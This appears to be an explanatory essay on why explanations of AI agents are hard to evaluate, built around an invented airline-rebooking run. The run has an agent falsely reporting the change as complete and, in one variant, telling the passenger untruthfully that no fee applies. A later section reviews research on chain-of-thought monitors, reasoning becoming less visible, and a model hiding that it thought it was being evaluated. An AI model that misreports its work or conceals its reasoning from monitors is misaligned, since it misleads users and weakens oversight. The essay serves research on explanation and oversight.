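# Why explanations of AI agents are hard to evaluate

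## Agents, execution traces and explanations

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, such as a search engine, a booking database or a command line, and reading what they return. People who rely on an agent sometimes want to know why it acted as it did. They can ask the agent, or they can give the log of its work to a second model and ask for a summary. Both are explanation methods, which are fixed procedures for turning a run of the agent (and sometimes a user's questions) into an explanation. To find out which of two methods is better, a researcher would ideally run a controlled experiment that changes only the method, but this is difficult to do with agents.

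### The agent loop

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into perception, reasoning and action. Perception takes in the user's prompt and prepares it. In reasoning, the language model interprets this input and decides what to do next. Action carries out the decision by calling an outside system. The system's output becomes new input for perception, and the cycle repeats, with a memory carrying information from one pass to the next. Strictly speaking, then, the agent is the language model together with the program that runs this loop.

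Coding assistants became agents within a few years. Early ones replied to a pasted piece of code with a suggestion, in a single exchange. Claude Code can go through a whole codebase, look up documentation, edit several files, run the result and adjust to what happens. Definitions vary slightly. Zhu and colleagues use "agentic system" only for several agents working together, while *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) treats "agent" and "agentic system" as synonyms. All the difficulties discussed below can arise with a single agent.

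Agents now complete fairly long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they had a 46% success rate in October 2026, up from 23% in March, on tasks from OpenAI's own research that would take a person two to four hours. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's models do better on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The hours in such figures are the time a human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, also measures a task by the time a human expert needs for it. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so they usually finish a four-hour task in much less than four hours. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand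 times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Researchers call a task like this, with many steps that depend on one another, a long-horizon task.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, call a run of an agent a trajectory and write it as one sequence:

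$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, o_{T-1}, s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's internal state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, which may be a tool call, and $o_t$ is the observation it receives. The next state incorporates this observation, and the agent chooses its next action from that state. This repeats until the run ends in state $s_T$. Success and failure are properties of the whole sequence.

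An execution trace is the log of a trajectory. Logs differ between agents, and they mix the substance of a run with timestamps, call identifiers and other bookkeeping. Vineis and colleagues therefore first convert every log into a standard sequence with six kinds of entry: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error and final response. A good log records the actions and observations more or less completely, but only part of the states. It includes whatever notes and reasoning the agent wrote down, but not the computation inside the language model.

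### An invented example

The following invented run serves as an example throughout. A passenger asks an airline's assistant, which is an agent, to move a booking from Tuesday to Thursday. The assistant takes eight steps, numbered from 1.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the passenger for the booking reference | The passenger supplies it |
| 2 | Looks up the booking | Tuesday flight, fare class "Saver" |
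| 3 | Writes a note of the details, with the fare class as "Flex" | The note goes into memory |
| 4 | Searches for flights on Thursday | One flight has seats |
| 5 | Calls the rebooking tool for Flex tickets | The tool accepts the request |
| 6 | Looks up the booking again | Thursday flight, status "awaiting fare check" |
| 7 | Emails the new itinerary | The email goes out |
| 8 | Tells the passenger that the change is complete | The run ends |

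Unlike a Flex ticket, a Saver ticket carries a change fee. The agent records the wrong fare class at step 3, and no later step corrects the error. At step 5 it chooses the wrong rebooking tool for the ticket, and at step 8 it reports success even though the change is still awaiting a check in the airline's record. The setting resembles TAU-bench Airline, one of the two agent benchmarks that Chaduvula and colleagues used.

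### Single predictions and whole runs

Most explanation methods come from a simpler setting, in which a model computes one output from one input, $y = f(x)$. For example, a model might estimate the chance of missing a connecting flight from the length of the layover, the airport and the hour. The model can be arbitrarily complex internally and still fit this setting, as long as people judge each prediction separately.

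Two well-known methods for such models are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). LIME varies the input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the prediction among the input features by averaging what each one adds across combinations of the others. Either might attribute most of the risk of a missed connection to the short layover, which is a reasonable explanation to give the passenger.

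At step 5 of the airline run, the agent's input includes the request, the booking record, its own note and the search results. An attribution method might find that the word "Flex" contributed most to the tool call. That finding could be correct but of limited use, because the agent itself had written "Flex" two steps earlier, just after reading a record that said "Saver". During a run, the agent produces part of its own later input, whereas in the simple setting the input comes from outside. The mistake worth finding may therefore be several steps before the action that somebody asks about.

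Chaduvula and colleagues argue that an explanation of an agent should show why it took a particular action at that moment, given its state and the available alternatives. They think scores for single steps can help if they come with a list of the actions the agent could have taken, the parts of its state relevant to the choice, and a way to connect the steps into an account of the run. In their experiments, attribution scores did not reliably locate the fault in a particular failed run.

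### Four kinds of explanation

Attribution scores, which measure how much each input, step or component contributed to a result, are only one of the things people call explanations of an agent. They come as numbers or rankings, and somebody still has to put them into words for the passenger.

Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Before step 5, the agent might have written that the fare is Flex, that no fee applies and that it can use the free rebooking tool. Text like this often improves a model's performance and makes the order of a run much easier to follow. But it is the model's own report, and Chaduvula and colleagues warn that it can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially where tool results or memory updates dominate the next decision. They recommend setting each stated intention beside the tool call and result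 that followed, so that a reader can see where the agent's actions differ from what it said it would do.

A self-explanation is an agent's own account of its behaviour, written in this case after the run. This is method A in the airline example, where the passenger types "Why did you use that rebooking tool?" and the agent replies. Unlike visible reasoning, the reply is written for a person who wants an answer, and with the whole run, including its outcome, in the agent's context. The reply is also new output, and nothing guarantees that it draws on whatever produced the action at step 5.

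In method B, the trace summary, a second model reads the log of the eight steps and summarises what the agent did and why. The simplest version is a single prompt. Vineis and colleagues built a more elaborate system, which breaks the user's goal into requirements that can be checked separately and then goes through the trace step by step. For each requirement, it records whether the agent's next action treats it as settled and whether the log contains evidence about it. The system distinguishes internal evidence, from the agent's own notes and tool inputs, from external evidence, which is what the environment returned. Every entry is either "open" or "satisfied", and "satisfied" requires a pointer to a specific place in the trace. A language model proposes the entries, and fixed rules reject those that lack proper support. A narrator then writes the explanation from the resulting report.

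Suppose one requirement in the airline run is that the fare allows a free change. The agent assumes this when it makes the tool call at step 5. The note from step 3 is internal evidence for the assumption, but there is no external evidence, since the booking record says "Saver". Vineis and colleagues label this combination "self grounded", and an attentive reader of the report would see that the agent had relied on its own note alone. But their scheme classes the combination as behaviour that matches the available evidence, so the mistake at step 3 would not appear among the mismatches the system flags. The pointers make a summary easy to check, but they do not by themselves identify the step that went wrong.

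Both human raters and model judges (language models that grade the output) found these narratives more faithful to the trace, and more complete, than narratives from a model that was only prompted to explain it. This result compares two versions of method B, so it doesn't show how either would compare with the agent's own account.

### Faithful, trace-faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the behaviour. It is trace-faithful if it agrees with the execution trace, whatever the inner causes were. It is plausible if it sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

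Suppose method A produces this reply: "Your ticket allows free changes, so I used the free rebooking tool." Most passengers would find it plausible. It is not trace-faithful, because the lookup at step 2 returned a Saver fare. But it may be a nearly correct account of the causes if the wrong note led to the tool call.

Suppose method B produces the summary "The agent recorded the fare as Flex at step 3 and therefore chose the Flex rebooking tool at step 5." The log shows both events but not that the first caused the second. The agent may have chosen the tool because it came first in its list of tools, and would have called it even if the note had been correct. The summary would then agree with the trace on every point that can be checked against it and still give the wrong cause. Method B could therefore score higher on trace-faithfulness while method A scores higher on faithfulness, over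 the same eight steps.

### What a controlled comparison requires

A controlled comparison of explanations A and B requires the same behaviour to explain, comparable users, repeatable conditions and an agreed score. For a model that makes single predictions, most of these requirements are easy to meet, and only the score is open to much dispute. The researcher can fix the model and the input, show two explanations of the same output to similar groups of readers, and repeat the study later.

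Each of the four conditions is hard to meet with an agent. A run contains many decisions, so method A may explain the tool call at step 5 while method B explains all eight steps, and the two explanations are then about different things. What a passenger writes also affects what the agent does next, so two passengers with the same request can get different behaviour from it. Giving the agent the same task again may not reproduce the run, since it may record the fare correctly the second time and never make the mistake. It is also hard to agree on a score, because a judge can check an explanation against the trace, but the trace does not contain the causes that a faithful explanation would have to name.

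## Choosing the standard an explanation must meet

Before comparing the agent's own account (method A) with the trace summary (method B), a researcher has to decide what would make one of them better. The four main standards are how closely an explanation matches the causes inside the model, how closely it agrees with the execution trace, how well it lets a person predict what the agent will do, and how much it helps with some further task, such as finding a fault. The two methods can rank differently under different standards, so the choice of standard may determine the result before anyone collects data.

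Plausibility is not on the list, although ratings of it are easy to collect. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that these ratings depend on who gives them. An explanation full of medical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor would notice its flawed reasoning. They also cite studies in which readers found explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

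### Three levels of evaluation

Much of the debate goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged explanations largely by "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. For example, the designers of a complex system cannot list every way it might fail, and an explanation may help someone notice a failure they missed.

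Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and the researcher measures whether the explanations help them. In a human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. This is cheaper and makes it easier to find participants. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for quality, without any human participants. This works best if earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy.

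Two of the simplified tasks they suggested are now common. In forward simulation, a person reads an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change to produce a different one. For application-grounded studies, they recommended using explanations written by humans as a baseline. In the airline case, an experienced booking clerk could read the log and write one. Without that baseline, a study might find that B beats A but miss that both are far worse than what a colleague would have written.

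The levels describe who does the evaluating and on what task, so the same standard can be tested at different levels. A test of fault-finding is application-grounded if the airline's engineers do it on real runs, and human-grounded if volunteers do it on toy examples. A test of trace agreement is functionally grounded if a program or a model judge does the checking. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which proxies suit which real applications, so anyone who scores explanations of agents by trace agreement alone is assuming that it is a suitable proxy for their application.

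### One run under four standards

Suppose again that the airline's agent called the Flex rebooking tool only because that tool comes first in its list. This time method A produces the explanation "I used the first rebooking tool on my list." Method B still attributes the call to the wrong note from step 3.

| Standard | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes inside the model | Gives the actual cause | Gives a wrong cause | A |
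| Agreement with the trace | The log confirms the call but not the reason | The log confirms both events | B |
| Predicting the agent on new Saver bookings with correct notes | The reader expects the Flex tool, which is right | The reader expects the tool for Saver tickets, which is wrong | A |
| Finding the first error in this run | The reader looks at step 5 | The reader looks at step 3, where the error is | B |

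The results in the last two rows depend on details that a researcher might choose without much thought. If the new bookings were all Flex tickets, readers of either explanation would correctly predict the Flex tool, and the prediction test would end in a tie. If the engineers' task were to stop the mistake from happening again, A would win the last row, because correcting the agent's notes would not change which tool it picks.

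If the wrong note really had caused the tool call, B would rank first in every row. The ranking changes with the standard when the obvious reading of the log is false. Such cases are a particular worry for trace agreement, the standard that fits the view of Chaduvula and colleagues that explanations of agents should rest on tool calls, state updates, retrieved evidence and feedback from the environment.

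*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) found a reversal of this sort with real data. One model predicted whether patients in intensive care would die, and its predictions were explained by both a single language model and a four-step pipeline. The pipeline interpreted the clinical data, consulted guidelines, weighed possible diagnoses and wrote up the result. Its explanations overlapped less with the features that SHAP ranked as most important, averaging only 0.077 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. But they scored 0.762 for grounding in clinical guidelines, against 0.143 for the single language model. The two systems' plausibility scores were similar, at 0.700 and 0.671, with widely overlapping margins of error.

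A hospital that wanted to know what the mortality model relied on would therefore prefer the single language model, while one that wanted explanations its doctors could check against guidelines would prefer the pipeline. SHAP only estimates what a model relies on, so the overlap score is an imperfect test of faithfulness. The study also used agents to explain single predictions, whereas methods A and B explain an agent.

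### Improving an agent and learning about it

One way to choose a standard is to start from what the user wants. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, discuss conversational explanations in which the model infers what the user knows and adapts to it. They think nobody can directly measure the user's resulting understanding of the model, so researchers need proxies suited to the user's goal. That goal may be to make the model behave better, which they call "case improve", or to learn something about the model, which they call "case learn".

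Both cases use a concept function, $f:(x,y)\mapsto c$, where $x$ is an input, $y$ is the model's output, and $c$ is whatever property of the two the user cares about. The property can be defined by humans, such as whether an answer is correct, or depend on the model, such as whether the model would refuse a request.

In the improve case, the user changes the model $M$ into a new version $M'$ based on an explanation. The explanation has helped if $f(x, M'(x))$ is better on average than $f(x, M(x))$. Kim and colleagues add that $M'$ should usually stay close to $M$ in other respects, since otherwise the user could swap in a better model. In their example, a model tells a developer that it understands a code base poorly and would benefit from documentation in its instructions. For the airline, $f$ could measure whether the agent used the right tool for the fare. A developer who read A's reply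 might reorder the tools, or make the agent look up the fare class immediately before rebooking, and then count the correct tool calls.

They anticipate the objection that this only measures model improvement, which other techniques might achieve without any explanation. The objection is weaker if the test compares explanations. When similar developers get the same agent and the same amount of time, and only the explanations differ, a difference in their results should come from the explanations. Adding a group with no explanation would show how much developers can improve the agent without one.

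In case learn, the user sees a new input (and perhaps the output) and makes a guess, $\hat{c}$. The researcher then compares the guess with the true value. Over $n$ new cases, the score is the share of correct guesses:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{c}_i = f(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

A reader of A or B might predict whether the agent will call the Flex tool for each of twenty new bookings. When researchers cannot look up the true value, Kim and colleagues use a further task instead. For example, if a chess program has taught a player a strategy that humans did not know, the researcher can check whether the player's rating goes up. They also warn that in a conversation the user's replies become part of the explanation method, which makes controlled comparisons much harder.

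Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Canada's Vector Institute, set a more practical standard. They would judge explanations of agentic systems by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures better than earlier approaches did, rather than by how accurately they represent the model's internals. Domain experts would use the explanations in realistic oversight work, and the researcher would measure whether the experts' interventions made the system safer. Zhu and colleagues also suggest building test systems with deliberate faults, so that the researcher knows where the fault is. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from reverse-engineering whole models to working directly on concrete safety problems.

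Kim and colleagues value human understanding for its own sake, because they worry that people will fall behind increasingly capable models. They would consider an explanation successful if it gave airline staff a better general picture of their agent, even if it never helped with a failure, but such an explanation would have little value under Zhu and colleagues' standard.

Their standard also combines diagnosis, prediction and prevention, which can favor different explanations. In the airline case, B is better for diagnosing where the run first went wrong, while A is better for predicting and preventing the next wrong tool call. An explanation can help diagnose a past run by pointing to the right place, even if it gives the wrong cause. A wrong cause is more likely to show when the explanation is used to predict or prevent errors in new runs. A study that claims to test usefulness should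 therefore measure at least one of prediction and prevention, and report it separately from diagnosis.

### The dispute over faithfulness tests

Some users still need the actual cause. If the airline suspects that its agent conceals fees, it will want to know what led to the tool call, and a summary that only helps engineers find errors will not be enough. Researchers usually test for faithfulness by changing or removing whatever the explanation cites and checking whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that these tests do not suit self-explanations. Their opinion paper reports no experiment and relies on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests.

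One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that language models are nondeterministic, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer. The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Yet a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it.

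The point about nondeterminism is correct, but it is a stronger objection to single trials than to the tests themselves. A researcher could give the model everything it had seen up to step 5 and let it choose a tool 100 times, then correct "Flex" to "Saver" in the note and repeat the 100 trials. Suppose the model picks the Flex tool 97 times with the original note and 95 times with the corrected one. The note evidently made little difference, and B's explanation is probably wrong. If the count fell from 97 to 20, B's explanation would be much more plausible. Random variation adds a margin of error to both counts, but enough repetitions make that margin small. Herrewijnen and colleagues ask for tests that take nondeterminism into account.

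Repetition shows only what tends to produce the tool call in that situation, but the passenger asked about one particular call. If the agent picks the Flex tool half the time whatever the note contains, the best answer may be that the call could have gone either way.

To control for sensitivity to wording, the researcher can also reword the note without changing the fare class. If this rewording changes the choice of tool as often as the correction does, the test gives no evidence that the fare class affected the choice.

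The argument about ignored input is partly self-defeating, because if an explanation cites certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that is a reason to doubt the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues concede. Two related difficulties are more serious. Edited inputs can look so unnatural that the model refuses or behaves oddly. Causes also may not be independent. If the wrong note and the order of the tools would each have been enough to produce the call, changing only one would make no difference, and both would appear irrelevant. The researcher would have to change them together to detect their effects, and the number of combinations grows quickly in a long run.

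Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model has access to the processes behind its own output, and they note that asking for an explanation can change the decision. The second concern applies to an agent that has to write down its reasons before each action, but not to method A, where the passenger asks only after the run has ended.

The paper instead proposes judging self-explanations by actionability, meaning whether they help people make good decisions and act on them. But it also says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so actionability still requires faithfulness tests. The more reasonable conclusion is that these tests need repetition and controls. The paper deliberately leaves out prediction as a standard, on the grounds that it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

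### Predicting answers to altered questions

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested that standard on single answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers either by reasoning step by step or by justifying them afterwards. Hong and Roth then altered the questions, and the test was to predict the model's answer to the altered version, first without the explanation and then with it.

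They altered the questions in seven ways. Three used language models prompted to write variations. The other four followed fixed recipes: replacing a key term, changing a quantifier ("Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?"), adding relevant facts, and changing an assumption behind the question.

The human part of the study had 28 volunteers and covered 50 of the original questions, with explanations from GPT-4. For each type of alteration, Hong and Roth evaluated 100 predictions:

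| How the question was altered | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Variation by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Variation by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Variation by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Explanations gave no benefit for two of the seven types, so the abstract overstates the improvement by calling it consistent. The overall gain was about 15 extra correct predictions out of 700, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. On questions with a changed assumption, people did worse than a coin flip even after reading the explanation.

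Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. Some of the increase may have come from seeing the same question twice, since the explanation always came in the second round. Still, it is bad for anyone overseeing an agent to gain much more confidence than accuracy. A researcher who had only asked people how well they understood the model would have reported a large success.

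The volunteers' written reasons help explain the differences between types. When the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, they could use it. When the altered question was nearly the same as the original, they assumed the same answer and were usually right, so the explanation added little. When the alteration changed a condition that the explanation did not mention, the explanation gave them no basis for a prediction. Sometimes an explanation misled them. One compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly predicted from it that the model would call police officers dangerous.

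Hong and Roth also gave the test to two model judges, which benefited much more than people did. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. Replaced terms gave the weaker judge its largest gain in four of six settings, while changed quantifiers were among the most helpful for the stronger judge. Added facts helped the stronger judge much less, because it already predicted 62.7% of those answers without an explanation, against 40.5% for the weaker judge. The judges' predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time. The tasks differed slightly, since a judge could conclude that the answer was impossible to infer while people had to guess. Even so, a study with only model judges would have greatly overstated how much explanations help people.

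Results for agents probably also depend on the choice of test cases, as the Flex and Saver bookings example suggests, although the models in this experiment are old and a yes/no question is far simpler than an agent's run. A researcher comparing A and B should fix the new cases before seeing any explanations, cover several types of change, and report each type separately. It also helps to check that some cases would lead readers of A and readers of B to different predictions, because cases where the predictions match can't show a difference between the two methods.

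### What visible reasoning and internal evidence can contribute

Visible reasoning is the most accessible evidence about causes. If the agent had written "I'll take the first rebooking tool" before step 5, B's summary would be hard to defend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors that saw the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions. It also found that longer reasoning was typically more informative, and that the leading models at the time were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

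*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning sometimes fails to reveal what drove its answer, even when the model needed that reasoning to reach it. The study intervened on the reasoning of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found such failures at all three levels of necessity it distinguished. Researchers had hoped that reasoning a model needs would show how it reached its answer, unlike reasoning that may be a justification added after the model worked out the answer internally. Manuvinakurike and colleagues (2025) had already questioned the explanatory value of agents' visible reasoning in *Thoughts without thinking*.

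Newer models also write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found the same in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which followed the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, they attributed the change to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation, as well as growing ability. In separate tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so the change alone is not evidence of deception.

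The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that restored much of the monitorability of models that researchers had deliberately degraded. The method also made the reasoning of ordinary models a better guide to their behaviour on three safety benchmarks.

Visible reasoning is better at supporting a claim about causes than at ruling one out. A stated intention that matches the next tool call is fairly good evidence that the intention led to the call. If the agent never mentions the tool list, that shows very little, because it may have used the list without writing about it. Method B reads the log, so if much of its advantage comes from the agent's written reasoning, it may lose that advantage when the airline switches to a newer model that writes less.

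The alternative is to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The two copies learn together to make the reconstruction close to the original, so a good description has to contain much of the information in the activation. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

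At step 5, a tool like this might produce a description that mentions either the Flex tool's position in the list or the fare class. The description would be useful but would not prove the cause, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it. The training also does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the descriptions, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

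Companies that develop frontier models now want more evidence of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that this makes methods for inspecting activations more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also calls for auditing techniques that examine more than the chain of thought.

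Most people who compare explanation methods do not work at these companies, so they cannot see the activations of a closed model. They can see those of open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for several. For a closed model, the best available test of what caused an action is usually to alter the recorded context and see how often the next action changes.

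## How users change the agent's behaviour and its explanations

Even when researchers have settled on a standard, participants can change what a study measures. During the task, a user's requests and replies affect which tools the agent calls, so they change the behaviour that needs explaining. After the task, the run is fixed, and the user's questions affect only the explanation. A researcher can show everyone the same recorded run, but people will still ask different questions about it.

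### Two travellers

Suppose Ana and Ben both hold Saver tickets for Tuesday and both want to fly on Thursday. Ana writes "Please move my booking to Thursday", and the agent takes the eight steps of the airline example, including the wrong tool call at step 5. Ben writes "It turns out my meeting is on Thursday, not Tuesday." The agent looks up his booking, finds a Thursday flight with free seats, tells him about it and stops without making a rebooking call. If Ana then judged the agent's own account (method A) and Ben judged the trace summary (method B), the study would compare an explanation of a wrong action with an explanation of a missing one.

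Suppose both travellers get Ana's run and use method A. Ana asks "Why did you use that rebooking tool?" and the agent falsely replies that her ticket allows free changes. Ben asks "Did you check whether there's a fee?" and the agent replies that it relied on its own note and that the airline still has to check the fare. Only Ben now has a reason to call the airline, although the run and the method were the same.

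With method A, a user's question can change the agent's behaviour as well as its explanation. The agent that answers Ben still has its tools, so his question may lead it to look up the booking again, notice the Saver fare and undo the change. The eight recorded steps do not change, but Ben may credit the explanation for the repair. Method B's model only reads the log, so it cannot repair anything. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher should switch off the agent's tools before the questions begin.

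### The same request in different words

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording alone affects email assistants. A language model rewrote each request in several styles, and a rule-based program produced versions in four varieties of English. Automatic checks confirmed that each version kept numbers and other fixed details, and a model judge checked that it still asked for the same thing. An indirect version hints at what the user needs, much as Ben did.

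The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on two tests of tool-using agents. ToolTalk counts a conversation as a success if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. WorkBench checks whether the agent leaves a simulated office in the right state. Brackets mark changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Wording | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 90.7% |
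| Indirect | −22.4 points | −10.7 points |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Emotionally charged | (−8.7) | −8.5 |
| Casual | (−4.0) | (−0.4) |
| Indian English | −14.7 | (−1.9) |
| Singapore English | −8.7 | −7.0 |

When requests were indirect or formal, the agents erred mostly by leaving work undone. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls they made fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, while the rate of incorrect actions did not clearly change. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks with no tool calls from 0.4% to 12.2%. Indirect wording rarely stopped the agent from acting, but the agent's calls matched the required ones less closely.

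Omissions like these are hard to explain. A summary of the logged events would leave out a call that never happened, although a system that lists a task's requirements, like that of Vineis and colleagues, could show that one is still unmet. A faithful explanation of Ben's run might also have to mention Ben's own sentence, because the agent would have rebooked if he had asked it to directly.

Some of the loss may come from rewriting itself. A concise version, which Chen and colleagues meant as a neutral control, also lowered the ToolTalk score by 9 points. The dialect versions were a deliberate worst case, with as many dialect features as the rules allowed. However, ToolTalk restored the correct history before each of the agent's turns, so an early mistake could not affect later ones. Real conversations have no such reset, so two users' runs could differ much more.

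Changing a single verb in a request can change whether a model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, pairs of coding requests that differed only in a verb such as "write" or "discuss". The model started a tool call for "write" and answered in text for "discuss". The researchers kept only pairs with this contrast, so the pairs do not show how often a verb matters. They also found a direction in the model's activations that controlled the choice. When they added it during long customer-service runs, the model called a tool on 70% of the turns where it would otherwise have replied in text. A random change of the same size to the activations had no effect.

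The verb experiment is weaker evidence of a problem than the email experiment. The email requests were for the same work, whereas "discuss this function" and "write this function" are different requests that a good agent should treat differently.

### What the agent remembers, and how people steer

A user can also affect a run through what the agent remembers from earlier conversations. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with five or six irrelevant facts about the user's private life. In one scenario the user liked to skim novels, which could lead the agent to set a data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive" before a large catalogue merge. Across 105 scenarios, memories that suggested impatience, thrift or a similar trait moved between 38% and 83% of the critical tool settings to a worse value,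 depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

These are worst cases, because an automatic procedure had revised the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible and some memories shared words with the tool settings. When Dabas and colleagues substituted memories of the same trait from other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Even so, an airline agent that remembers Ben as thrifty might favour the tool for free changes. All participants in a comparison should therefore start with an agent that has the same memory, or none.

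People also differ in how they steer an agent while it works. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorts real coding sessions by the user's behaviour. In the most common type, the user was an "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and closely corrects the agent's output. Vague requesters leave most decisions to the agent, and mind changers switch goals partway through.

When a user changes their mind, the timing can decide the outcome. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes two agents given the same shopping task and random seed. One agent had already submitted an exchange when the user asked for a return, and the changed order made the return impossible. In the other dialogue, the user switched to a return before the agent had submitted anything, and the return went through. The paper presents such cases only as illustrations, because the two dialogues had developed separately and the difference in outcome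 could not be attributed to the agents.

The style of the first message may also affect whether the user gets a chance to say more. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, studied 16,447 requests for advice from public chatbot logs. Long messages with little usable information got a direct answer 19% of the time, compared with 67% for a baseline group. The chatbots asked 8.1% of the users who wrote these long messages what they meant, compared with 6.7% of the baseline group and 11.9% of users who wrote short, vague messages about their own situation. The association may not be causal, because people who write differently may also want different things. The data also cover only first replies, and these came from chatbots, not agents.

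Baek and colleagues also found that these styles were largely independent of topic. A study that varies only the task, such as refunds, upgrades and lost luggage, could therefore still have passengers who all write in much the same way. It would be safer to recruit people with different styles or assign styles to them.

### The person as part of the method

Kim and colleagues describe explanatory dialogue as "human-entangled-in-the-loop". In the more familiar human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person might approve or rate a system's output, but in an explanatory dialogue the person's replies are also input for the next part of the explanation. Method A's third answer to Ana depends on what she wrote after the first two, which depends on how she understood them, so Ana helps produce the explanation.

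Studies are hard to reproduce because even if a second team used the same agent, recorded run and opening question, its participants would have different conversations. Kim and colleagues point out that even experts who went to the same school and work on the same project may prefer to learn in different ways, such as from text or from pictures. The model's replies also vary.

Isolating causes also becomes difficult. If users of method A end up with a better understanding, it may be because A's answers were clearer, or because its first answer happened to mention the fare, which prompted a useful question about fees. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about agentic systems, where a user's interpretation depends on the path the conversation took.

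The number of paths grows quickly. With four plausible follow-up questions at each of five turns, there are

$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

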